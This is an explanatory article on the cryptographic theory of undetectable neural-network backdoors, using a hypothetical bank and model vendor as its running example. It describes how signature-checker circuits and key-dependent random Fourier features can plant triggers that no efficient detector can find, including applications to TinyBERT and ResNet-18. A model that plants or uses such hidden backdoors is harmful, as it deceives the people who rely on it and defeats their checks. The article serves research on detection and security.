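# Defining neural network backdoors by comparison with honest training

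## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean that two models cannot be told apart?

A planted backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden way of changing the model's output that the model's producer put there on purpose. Research on backdoors developed within computer security, and since 2022 cryptographers have taken over a good part of it. They worry about outsourced training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Many organisations lack the computing power and expertise to train one, so they pay someone else to do it and then have to decide how far to trust the model they receive.

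*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that orders a loan classifier from a company called Snoogle. The classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested sum, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle never saw and finds that it is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built the model so that anyone who knows the method can guarantee approval of any application by changing a few low-order digits of the requested sum, and Snoogle can sell that method to applicants.

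The accuracy test worked as intended. It estimates how often the model errs on the applications the bank normally receives, and applications that carry the right pattern are too rare to turn up by accident. If one application in a billion happens to carry it, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including any. The four digits in this example allow only 10,000 endings, so the bank could try them all, but the mathematical constructions use longer inputs, which have far too many possible changes to try. The bank needs a test for the trick itself, and it is not obvious that one exists.

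### Backdoors, adversarial examples and natural triggers

A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that sets off the unwanted behaviour. The backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder turn ordinary inputs into triggering ones. A bank that catches its model approving a strange application has seen a trigger at work, but does not yet know whether anyone planted it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong, whether or not anyone tampered with the model. Honest classifiers have many of them. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture, gives a geometric reason. If inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an inequality due to Michel Talagrand implies that almost every string lies within roughly √n bit-flips of one the classifier gets wrong.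 For strings of a million bits, about 99% are within 3,000 flips of an error. The argument covers most inputs, not all, and requires the bits to vary independently, which the entries on a loan form do not. Still, it suggests that small harmful changes are to be expected in high-dimensional classifiers generally.

A naturally arising trigger is more specific. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes it informally as one fixed transformation that works on any input. A person still sees the original class but the model outputs another, even though the training data were clean and the training procedure was standard. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) traces such triggers to spurious correlations in the training data. Suppose that, by coincidence, most past applicants who asked for a sum ending in 37 repaid their loans. A model could learn this correlation,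 and asking for a sum ending in 37 would then work much as Snoogle's trick does, though nobody planted it. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one detection contest, up to 40% of the clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

People confuse backdoors with adversarial examples because the two overlap. An application that Snoogle has doctored is an adversarial example if the bank ought to have refused the loan. A planted backdoor differs in its origin and in who can use it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may search for natural adversarial examples, while a planted backdoor comes with a key that only the trainer and the trainer's friends hold. They also show that a dishonest trainer can imitate a training method that guarantees a model has no adversarial examples, and deliver a model in which every input has one. A backdoor can also work with a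 far smaller change to the input. For inputs with d coordinates, the change is about d^ε for a small ε that the attacker chooses, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples.

None of this helps the bank directly, because it cannot learn a model's history or anyone's private knowledge from a file of weights. It can only compare the file with what an honest trainer would have delivered.

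### Honest training yields many different networks

Suppose the bank had the resources to check Snoogle's work by training a second classifier with the same recipe and data. The two sets of weights would differ even if Snoogle had trained honestly, so the difference would not be evidence of a backdoor. Training normally starts from randomly chosen weights and runs through the examples in a random order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models, attributes the differences between its own runs to these two sources.

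Tiny differences in training can produce different networks. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks that were identical, including the order of their data, except for one small nudge to the weights of one copy. Nudging a single weight early in training reliably sent the two copies to different solutions, but the same nudge later did not. Some variation remains even when every random choice is fixed. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with the same starting weights, data order and training noise, and rounding differences in the hardware alone typically left the final weights 5–6% apart.

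The networks in that last experiment performed almost identically, so networks with different weights can still behave alike. When the random choices also vary, behaviour changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites two runs of a standard image-classification recipe whose accuracy differed by 1.3%.

"Honest training" therefore refers to a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each network the recipe could produce. Snoogle's tampered procedure is also random, so it has its own distribution. The bank has one network and wants to know which distribution it was drawn from. Some networks may be possible under both procedures. If the bank has one of these, it can at most infer from the weights that one origin is more likely than the other.

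The attacker can also exploit the randomness. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draws.

### Measuring how well a test works

Cryptographers have a standard way of asking whether two distributions differ in any way that matters. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a network from honest training on heads, from tampered training on tails. A distinguisher is any procedure that takes the network and either flags it or lets it pass. It may inspect weights, run the network on a million inputs, or train another network to do the judging. Its distinguishing advantage is

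advantage = | Pr[flags a tampered model] − Pr[flags an honest model] |

A test that flags 5% of honest models and 9% of tampered ones has an advantage of 0.04. A test that flags every model catches all the tampered ones but has an advantage of zero, because its verdict carries no information. Minaud (2019), in *Techniques in Cryptography and Cryptanalysis*, measures the same quantity by how often the test guesses correctly when a fair coin decides whether it is given an honest or a tampered model. The first test is right 52% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing.

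Such a test would be almost worthless in daily use. If 100 of 100,000 models had been tampered with, it would flag 9 of them along with 4,995 honest models. A cryptographer would still count an advantage of 0.04 as a clear success for the detector, because small advantages add up over repeated tests. If Snoogle sells many independently trained models, the bank can test each one and count the flags. With enough models, the difference between 5% and 9% becomes obvious.

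So the standard has to be much stricter than "small". Let n be the security parameter, a number that sets, for example, the length of the secret key. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Minaud proves that k independent samples raise the best possible advantage at most k-fold, so a negligible advantage stays negligible over any number of samples that an efficient tester could collect.

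The tester's running time also needs a limit, because a detector with unlimited time could try every possible key. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test (one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n) has more than a negligible advantage.

"Polynomial" and "negligible" both describe what happens as n grows, but a bank owns one network of one size. *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) replaces the two words with numbers, requiring that no test that runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε. This allows claims about an actual product, such as "no test of fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰." The asymptotic version makes proofs easier, and most theorems about backdoors use it, so it takes further work to turn such a theorem into a guarantee about a particular file of weights.

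With no time limit, the largest advantage any test could have is the total variation distance. This is half the sum, over all possible networks, of the absolute difference between a network's probabilities under the two procedures. If the test above captured every difference between the procedures, the networks would fall into two groups, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 under honest training and 0.91 and 0.09 under tampered training. Both differences are 0.04, so half their sum is also 0.04, which equals the test's advantage. Minaud proves that this formula always gives the largest advantage, and that the best test flags a network exactly when tampered training is more likely than honest training to produce it. There is no guarantee that this test can be run in a practical amount of time.

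The two notions can therefore differ widely. Tampered networks may all carry a pattern that anyone able to try 2¹²⁸ keys would find. The total variation distance is then close to its maximum of 1, even though no efficient test does better than guessing. A small distance limits how well any test can do, however long it runs, but it may still be too large to count as negligible. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors whose distance from honest training shrinks as the input grows relative to the first layer, but too slowly to be negligible.

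The bank's accuracy check, which flags a model if it gets fewer than 95% of the held-out applications right, is an efficient distinguisher. If tampered and honest models are computationally indistinguishable, they pass this check, and any other efficient check the bank might think of, at practically the same rate.

### What the detector may look at

What a test can detect also depends on its access to the model. A black-box detector can only give the model inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box detector has the model's complete description, including the architecture and every weight, and in some versions the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that security researchers often use these terms for the attacker's access, but here they always refer to the detector's access.

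Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates black-box and white-box access with two kinds of customer. A company with no machine-learning staff gives a contractor its data, lets the contractor choose the network, and tests the product only by using it. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computers specifies the architecture and training procedure, and inspects the finished weights. The second company is harder to fool because a white-box detector can also run the network, so any backdoor that escapes it would escape a black-box detector too. But some backdoors escape only black-box detectors. For example, a few lines of extra code that check for a secret password could be invisible to anyone who only submits inputs and obvious to anyone who opens the file.

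### Cryptographic tools

The constructions repeatedly use three tools from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A digital signature is a tag on a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

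These tools allow a proof by reduction. The prover shows how to convert any efficient test that spots the backdoor into an efficient method for, say, forging signatures. So if no efficient method can forge signatures, no efficient test can spot the backdoor. The result is conditional because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. But the encryption that banks already use relies on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects it must also doubt that encryption.

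### Why cryptographers wanted a definition

Before 2022 the word "undetectable" had no agreed meaning in this field. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a cycle of attacks and defences. Attacks such as BadNets planted triggers by slipping doctored examples into the training data. Defences such as spectral signatures then looked for the statistical traces that such examples leave inside the network, and new attacks followed. Neither the attacks nor the defences came with a guarantee. According to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the first definition of a neural network backdoor was informal and included no guarantee about detection.

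Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a cat-and-mouse game and give a fair example. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built backdoors by editing a network's weights by hand, and asserted that these backdoors introduced no artifacts because existing defences failed to find any. The experiment showed the limits of those defences, but it could not establish that the backdoors were undetectable in a strict sense, because a later detector might find them. Goldwasser and colleagues think some of them may well be undetectable in that sense.

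Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the situation reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why. For digital signatures, that period ended in 1988, when Goldwasser and two colleagues produced the first scheme with a fully rigorous proof of security. Such a proof must cover every efficient attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A similar proof for backdoors must cover every efficient detector, which requires first defining what the detector has to distinguish the tampered model from.

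## How does the standard definition use honest training as its reference?

Goldwasser and colleagues compare a tampered model with the output of a specific training algorithm, called Train. For the bank, Train is the training procedure in its contract with Snoogle, which specifies the architecture, the optimisation method and how to draw the starting weights. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if no efficient test can distinguish the networks that Snoogle's tampered procedure produces from those that Train produces. Later papers on provably undetectable backdoors adopt this definition or adjust one part of it.

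### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Train is a randomised algorithm that can draw labelled examples from a data distribution D. For the bank, D describes which applications come in and the right decision for each. Given the security parameter n, Train runs in time polynomial in n and returns a classifier h, which labels every input +1 or −1 (approve or refuse). The definition does not require Train to be a good algorithm.

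Backdoor works under the same conditions but returns a backdoor key bk along with a classifier h̃. Snoogle delivers h̃ and keeps bk. The definition does not specify a method, so Backdoor may alter the training examples, edit the weights after training, or follow Train exactly except in its random draws.

Activate puts the key to use. It takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′. Definition 4.1 of the paper imposes two conditions on it:

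‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x) for every x in S

The number γ limits how far Activate may move an input, in some agreed measure of distance such as the number of changed coordinates. Without this limit, Activate could replace a weak application with someone else's strong one, and the attacker would not need a backdoor.

S is the set of inputs on which the backdoor must work. Ideally it contains every input, but some constructions may fail on inputs near the decision boundary. In one, the key almost exactly negates the score that determines the decision, but the small error may keep the decision from changing when the score is close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues call this ironic, because ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples work well on those inputs.

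The second condition compares h̃'s output on x′ with its output on x, not with the correct label. If h̃ wrongly refuses a sound applicant, the trigger therefore produces the correct decision. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) instead requires h̃(x′) to differ from the honest model's label for x. Neither version quite fits the loan business, because a trigger that only reverses decisions would turn good applicants away. For models that output a number between −1 and +1, the 2022 paper has a version in which the key holder also picks a target, +1 or −1, and Activate must bring the output to within a margin β of it.

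Bogdanov and colleagues use a different activation condition. They still compare honest and backdoored models, but their Activate returns a different input to which the model responds almost identically.

### Three grades of undetectability

Under Definition 4.6, the backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, the outputs h and h̃ are indistinguishable. The detector receives the classifier but not the key. Because the condition covers every D, Snoogle cannot rely on convenient data, and the detector can be specialised for one distribution, such as loan applications.

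The definition comes in three grades, which differ in what the detector A sees. White-box undetectability is the strongest. If A outputs 1 to flag a model, the requirement is

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

Here negl(n) stands for some negligible function. The probabilities cover the random choices in training as well as any that A makes. For black-box undetectability the inequality is the same, but A has only query access, which cryptographers write as a superscript:

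| Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

In the MIT lecture notes of Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, the detector also gets the training data in both cases. The 2022 paper describes the same setup in its introduction, but its formal definition mentions only the model.

Statistic-access undetectability is the weakest grade. The detector never handles the model and learns only averages over the data. Let Q be an agreed list of quantities q that someone can compute from the model's output and the true label Y. The requirement is

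| E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)] | ≤ ε for every q in Q

If q is 1 when output and label differ and 0 otherwise, the average is the error rate. A bank that sees only a test laboratory's accuracy figure knows only this average. The bound ε is a fixed tolerance and need not be negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues include this grade for completeness but design their own constructions for the other two.

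Undetectability forces h̃ to be about as accurate as h. A simple test draws one fresh application along with the right decision, runs the model on it, and flags the model if it errs. The advantage of this test is the difference between the average error rates of Backdoor's networks and Train's. If triggers made up one in n² of the ordinary applications, and each caused an error that an honest model would not have made, the advantage would be 1/n², which is not negligible. So the inputs that set off the backdoor must make up a negligible fraction of the data. Snoogle's networks can't be noticeably more accurate than Train's either. If Train's networks err on a fifth of applications, Snoogle's must also err on about a fifth, because a lower error rate would make them detectable too.

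Although triggers are rare, a backdoor can still work on every input, because every application may have a trigger within distance γ. In the paper's simplest construction, a given input is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of key, but changing at most n + 1 coordinates turns any input into one.

### What an onlooker learns from seeing triggers

Besides the bank, Snoogle has to worry about its customers. A customer who buys one approval sees the application before and after doctoring. If this is enough to work out how to doctor other applications, the customer can start a competing business.

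Kalavasis and colleagues discuss a crude backdoor in which the model checks the least significant digits of the input for a fixed password. If the model stores only a version of the password scrambled by a one-way function, nobody can read the password from the weights. But every application that Snoogle doctors contains the password, so anyone who buys one can learn it.

Non-replicability rules this out. Definition 4.7 states it by comparing two worlds, a common device in cryptography. In the real world, an outsider has h̃ and may also send polynomially many inputs to Activate, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. In the ideal world, the outsider has h̃ and nothing else. In both, the outsider wins by producing two inputs within distance γ of each other that h̃ labels differently. Kalavasis and colleagues write p_real and p_ideal for the chances of winning. The backdoor is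 non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider in the real world, some efficient outsider in the ideal world does practically as well:

p_real − p_ideal ≤ negl(n)

The real-world outsider is not allowed to submit a trigger that came from Activate. Requiring only a new starting input would not be enough, because the outsider could take a trigger from Activate, change it slightly until the model returned to its normal answer, and submit the changed input and the old trigger as a new pair.

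Goldwasser and colleagues explain in Remark 4.8 why the definition does not simply require that no outsider can find such a pair. That requirement might be impossible to satisfy, because h̃ may have adversarial examples besides the planted ones. Undetectability makes it even harder to satisfy. Suppose a standard search finds adversarial examples within distance γ in the networks that Train produces. It must then succeed about as often on Backdoor's networks, since otherwise its failures could be used to detect the backdoor. For such a Train, an undetectable backdoor therefore cannot prevent outsiders from finding such pairs. The MIT notes nevertheless define non-replicability in absolute terms, requiring that finding a suitable x′ be computationally hard given only h̃. This version is easier to teach, but it restricts the definition to training algorithms whose networks have no easily found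 adversarial examples within the bound.

If Train guarantees that its networks have no adversarial examples within γ, the absolute and comparative versions are nearly equivalent. An outsider who found one in h̃ would prove that h̃ did not come from Train, so white-box undetectability makes p_ideal negligible. Non-replicability then makes p_real negligible too, so even an outsider who has bought many triggers has only a negligible chance of making another.

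The comparative form, however, measures only what an outsider gains by seeing triggers, so it is easy to satisfy when outsiders can already make triggers without seeing any. If the weights contain the password in plain text, anyone who opens the file can make triggers. Then p_ideal is close to 1, so seeing triggers adds little, and the backdoor counts as non-replicable.

Definition 4.1 can be satisfied even when nobody tampers with the model. Suppose Backdoor runs Train unchanged and returns a copy of the model as the "key", which the definition permits. Suppose also that Activate is a standard search for adversarial examples and succeeds on every input in S. The pair is perfectly undetectable, because h̃ is an honest network, and non-replicable, because anyone with the model can run the same search. So the 2022 definitions do not by themselves ensure that the key gives its holder an advantage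 over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly object that the 2022 paper never analyses whether an outsider could do as well as the key holder. Their own definition also requires that efficient outsiders fail at something the key holder can do.

### The same backdoor against two training algorithms

Undetectability is always relative to a named Train. A toy case shows how much depends on the name.

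Suppose Snoogle's Backdoor trains an ordinary loan classifier and generates a pair of keys for digital signatures. It then attaches a small circuit that contains the public key and checks whether certain low-order digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the network approves the loan. Otherwise, the ordinary classifier decides. Snoogle keeps the secret signing key as bk.

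Suppose the bank's contract names a training algorithm called Plain, which trains the same ordinary classifier and adds nothing to it. A white-box detector can search the file for a signature checker, so it will flag every network from Snoogle and none from Plain, an advantage of 1. A black-box detector does much worse because the two kinds of network differ only on applications that carry a valid signature, which the detector cannot forge. Relative to Plain, the backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable but obvious to anyone who reads the weights.

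Now suppose the contract names a different algorithm, Checked, which trains the ordinary classifier, generates a pair of keys, attaches the same circuit, and erases the secret key. This would be unusual, but a software firm might do it if its standard template included an override that nobody uses. The search for a signature checker now flags every network from either source, so its advantage is 0. No other test does better, even with unlimited time, because Backdoor and Checked produce exactly the same distribution of networks. They differ only in whether someone still has the secret key. Snoogle's procedure has not changed, but it is white-box undetectable with respect to Checked.

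This should not reassure the bank, because every network from Checked also has a trigger close to every application. The bank is safe only as long as nobody can sign. Undetectability with respect to Checked is a weak guarantee, since it means only that the backdoored networks look no worse than Checked's.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes an honest classifier that uses a signature checker as a defence. In the basic scheme, each input arrives with a short signature, and the classifier rejects the input if the signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input would have to forge a new signature, which no efficient attacker can do. A bank that ordered such a classifier would expect to find a signature checker in the file, so the search that works against Plain would be useless. The bank could still look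 at what the checker does. In the scheme of Garg and colleagues, a bad signature blocks the input, whereas in Snoogle's network a good signature overrides the decision.

Whether an obfuscated model counts as undetectable depends on the honest training process it is compared with. In 2021 Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used obfuscation to build a model that fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this model does not meet their definition of undetectability when the comparison is with natural training algorithms, because those algorithms do not output obfuscated programs. Kalavasis and colleagues choose an honest process that obfuscates every network before release, so an obfuscated file is no longer suspicious.

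There may also be no specified training algorithm Train to compare against. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study downloaded pretrained models, whose weights follow no known distribution. They replace Train's output with their own distribution over networks they argue are clean.

### Procedures, and large n

Indistinguishability compares distributions, so undetectability is a property of the pair Backdoor and Train, not of any single network. In the toy case, Snoogle and an honest user of Checked could by chance deliver identical files. Only one of them would be exploitable, and the bank could not tell which by examining the files.

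Requiring that no efficient algorithm can tell one fixed honest network from one fixed backdoored network would not solve this problem, because some efficient algorithm can. Such an algorithm can store the backdoored network, compare it with the network it is given, and flag a match, which gives it an advantage of 1. The definition covers every efficient algorithm that exists, so this one counts even though nobody would know how to write it beforehand.

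Kalavasis and colleagues describe a subtler version of the mistake. Suppose a trainer hides the backdoor behind a logical formula, and any assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula acts as the password. Backdoored models get a formula that has a solution, and honest models get one that has none. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula has a solution. This does not hide the backdoor if the formula is always the same, because some test has the solution written into it and can detect the backdoor by trying it. The problem must be hard for an instance that the trainer draws at random, not just in the worst case. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore replace the formula with a number that is either truly random or the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that efficient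 tests cannot tell from a random one.

Snoogle should draw a new key for each customer, because the guarantee for many models assumes that they are independent samples. If Snoogle built the same public key into two banks' networks, each file might look honestly trained on its own, but the banks could compare them and find the match.

The definition is also asymptotic, so it sets no condition at any particular value of n. A version of Backdoor that wrote the word "tampered" into every file for n below one million, and worked flawlessly above that, would still qualify as undetectable. The bank's supplier also can't always make n large. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice the inputs must be longer than n, and a loan application has a limited number of digits.

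*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* implements one of the 2022 constructions in ordinary Python, at sizes far from the asymptotic regime. The inputs have at most 128 coordinates, and the keys change at most 40 of them. Its authors chose these sizes for convenience and warn that the hardness theorems do not apply to every size, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for small numbers. Their six statistical tests found no significant difference between a backdoored and a clean model, but at these sizes the theorem does not rule out another test that would find one.

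## How can a backdoor that meets the definition be planted?

Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. In the first, the bank can only query its classifier, and Snoogle can attach a signature checker to any model. In the second, the bank reads every weight, so Snoogle has to hide the key in the random numbers that training uses, which works only for certain simple networks.

### A checksum that almost nothing passes

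A simpler version without cryptography helps explain the signature construction. An input is a list of d numbers. Snoogle divides the d positions into n groups of about equal size, where n is large (the paper suggests 2,048) but much smaller than d, and tosses a coin for each group to get a string v of n bits. The check counts the non-negative numbers in each group of an input and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The input passes if all n bits match v.

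Any given input matches each coin with probability 1/2, so it passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability comes from Snoogle's coin tosses, not from the data, so it is equally small for every application the bank might use as a test. But anyone who knows v can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one number in each group that has the wrong bit. This takes at most n flips, or about n/2 on average, and doesn't change the magnitude of any number.

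Snoogle then runs the original network and the checker side by side and joins them with a switch. The combined network returns the original network's answer if the input fails the check, and the sign of one particular coordinate if it passes. Snoogle sets that sign to plus for an approval or minus for a refusal. Setting it may make its group's count wrong, so the total can reach n + 1 changes. A neural network can do all of this because simple threshold units can compute AND, OR and NOT, and therefore any logical circuit.

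The weakness is that anyone who can read the weights can find v in them. A customer who knows the groups can recover v without the weights, from the parities of a single doctored application. Even without knowing the groups, a customer can work out the method from enough triggers.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

With the checksum, whoever can check an input can also make one pass. A digital signature separates these two abilities. Snoogle generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, and puts only vk into the network. An input is now a string of bits with three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and a block σ that is exactly as long as a signature, n bits. The backdoored classifier is

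h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the ordinary classifier. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs the pair (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature into σ. At most n + 1 bits change, and the output is exactly +1. The earlier toy case of Plain and Checked used the same circuit in outline.

As in the toy case, the two networks answer differently only when a query contains a valid signature. The advantage of a detector that can only query the network therefore cannot exceed the probability that it submits a valid signature.

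A forger can exploit this with only a stranger's public key. The forger trains an ordinary classifier, attaches a signature checker for that key, and lets the detector query the result. The forger verifies each query and stops at the first one that passes, which is a forged signature. The forger succeeds with probability at least equal to the detector's advantage, so if the signature scheme is secure, the advantage is negligible.

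The same argument applies to someone who has read the weights and wants a single input on which h and h̃ disagree. The weights contain vk, but a forger is already assumed to have vk. So a bank that has found the checker still cannot trigger it.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, because Naor and Yung (1989) and Rompel (1990) showed how to build signature schemes from them. It holds for every training procedure, and Snoogle does not need the training data, because it adds the checker to a finished classifier.

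### Why buying triggers does not help

A customer who has bought a hundred approvals holds a hundred valid signatures. The standard security definition for signatures covers this case, because it lets the forger request signatures on messages of its choice before it has to produce a new one.

The proof needs a slightly stronger definition of signature security, which also forbids finding a second signature for a message that already has one. Otherwise a customer could make a new trigger from an old one by changing σ to another valid signature. The signature must also cover y. If it covered only w, a customer could flip y and turn a purchased approval into a refusal without Snoogle's help.

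Definition 4.7 is comparative, so the formal proof must construct an outsider who does as well as the customer without seeing any triggers. This outsider generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's public key in the network with the new one, and runs the customer's attack on the altered network. Whenever the attack needs a trigger, the outsider signs one with the new secret key. The attack works as well as before because both public keys come from the same distribution.

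The attack produces two nearby inputs with different labels. Neither input can carry a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery, so both labels come from the ordinary classifier h. The pair therefore works equally well against the network with Snoogle's original key. Anything the customer can do beyond reusing old triggers exploits natural adversarial examples of h, which were available without buying anything.

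### What a reader of the weights sees

This proof does not hide the checker, so a white-box detector can find it as easily as in the comparison with Plain. Goldwasser and colleagues make the checker less conspicuous by choosing a signature scheme whose verification consists mostly of linear equations modulo a number q. Sine functions suit this arithmetic because they repeat at regular intervals, and the whole check fits into four layers. The result looks more like a trained network than an arbitrary circuit does, but they do not prove that it escapes a white-box detector. They also judge that simply obfuscating the network would not give such a proof, because the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak.

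Later implementations confirm that the construction is practical against users who only run the model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* stamped a message and its signature into the lowest-order bits of chosen pixels and ran the checker as a separate block beside ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, accuracy was 80.11% for clean images and 1.03% for stamped ones. If even one pixel of the stamp was in the wrong place, the classifier behaved normally. With the longest signatures, decoding the stamp made the model take up to 25.8 times as long to run, which an attentive user might notice.

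However, part of the theorem does not hold for this version. The signature covers a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, but not the image itself, so a customer can copy the stamped bits onto a different image and the signature will still be valid. In the 2022 construction, the signature covers everything in the input except σ, so a copied signature fails.

The construction also works on language models. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) attached a checker to TinyBERT, a small model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing and uses the same transformer architecture as modern language models. The trigger was a 256-character signature at the end of the text, which a program would accept but a human reader would find odd. The checker caused no measurable delay.

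A second version used a neural network for the verification and took 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the plain model. Most of the extra time went into an unusual hash function, a program that condenses the message before signing. Van Harskamp found that the published design of this function made it easy to find different messages with the same hash, called collisions, and had to exclude certain values. A collision would let a customer move a signature from one message to another, so disguising the checker as a neural network can weaken the security that the proof relies on.

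### Hiding the key in random features

For a bank that inspects the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a network with no extra parts. It comes from a training method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m units, and training never adjusts this layer. For each unit i, the trainer draws a vector gᵢ of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a number bᵢ between 0 and 1. The unit computes one feature of the input x:

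φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The data determine only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier returns the sign of the sum of all wᵢφᵢ(x). With enough units, this method approximates a more powerful one that requires more computation.

The backdoor exploits the fact that a cosine repeats. Adding a whole number to ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ leaves the feature unchanged, while adding 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2 reverses its sign. So Snoogle wants a vector bk such that

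⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ ≈ a whole number + 1/2, for every unit i

Adding bk to any input then reverses every feature, which reverses the weighted sum and therefore the decision. This works for any output weights, so Snoogle can train them with any honest procedure, including one designed to resist adversarial examples.

If the vectors gᵢ were drawn honestly, a candidate for bk would almost never work. Unless the candidate is very short, its inner product with a given gᵢ is within 0.01 of the required values only about 2% of the time, and this would have to happen for thousands of units at once. Snoogle therefore picks bk first and then draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution that fits it.

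In this distribution, called "Gaussian pancakes", the vectors lie close to a stack of thin parallel layers at right angles to bk. Along any direction at right angles to bk, the vectors follow an ordinary bell curve. Along bk, they follow the same curve in outline, but with narrow gaps. If bk changes 100 coordinates, the paper's formula gives it a length of 20, and the layers are then 0.05 apart on a bell curve of width 1. Anyone who knows bk can see the layers immediately by computing the vectors' inner products with it, but without bk, one must find its direction among all those in a space of many dimensions.

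This backdoor can fail near the decision boundary because the inner products are only approximately right. If each inner product is within τ of its target, each reversed feature is off by at most 2πτ. If the squares of the output weights also add up to 1, the total score is off by at most 2πτ√m. For m = 10,000 units and τ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 0.0006, so the backdoor works on every input whose score is further from zero than that.

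### From a detector to a lattice problem

The proof that no efficient detector can find the layers relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of k standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is random and unrelated to y, or somebody has computed it as

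z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction shared by all pairs, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√k, and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means that only the part after the decimal point is kept. The task is to decide which kind of pairs one has.

A detector for Snoogle's networks would solve this problem. The argument has three steps.

1. Start with a set of m vectors that are either all normal or all layered. Use them as the hidden layer, draw the numbers bᵢ, train the output weights on the data, and give the network to the detector. If the vectors are normal, this is exactly how an honest trainer builds a network. If they are layered, it is exactly how Snoogle does. The detector's advantage therefore carries over in full to the task of recognising layered vectors.

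2. Take a supply of CLWE pairs, keep those with z close to 1/2, and discard z. If z had nothing to do with y, the remaining vectors are ordinary normal vectors. If z came from the secret direction, then γ⟨y, s⟩ must be close to a whole number plus 1/2, so the remaining vectors are layered. A test for layers is thus also a test for CLWE.

3. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient test for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like a grid in many dimensions. One problem is to tell whether its shortest nonzero vector is below some length or above a polynomial multiple of that length. The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

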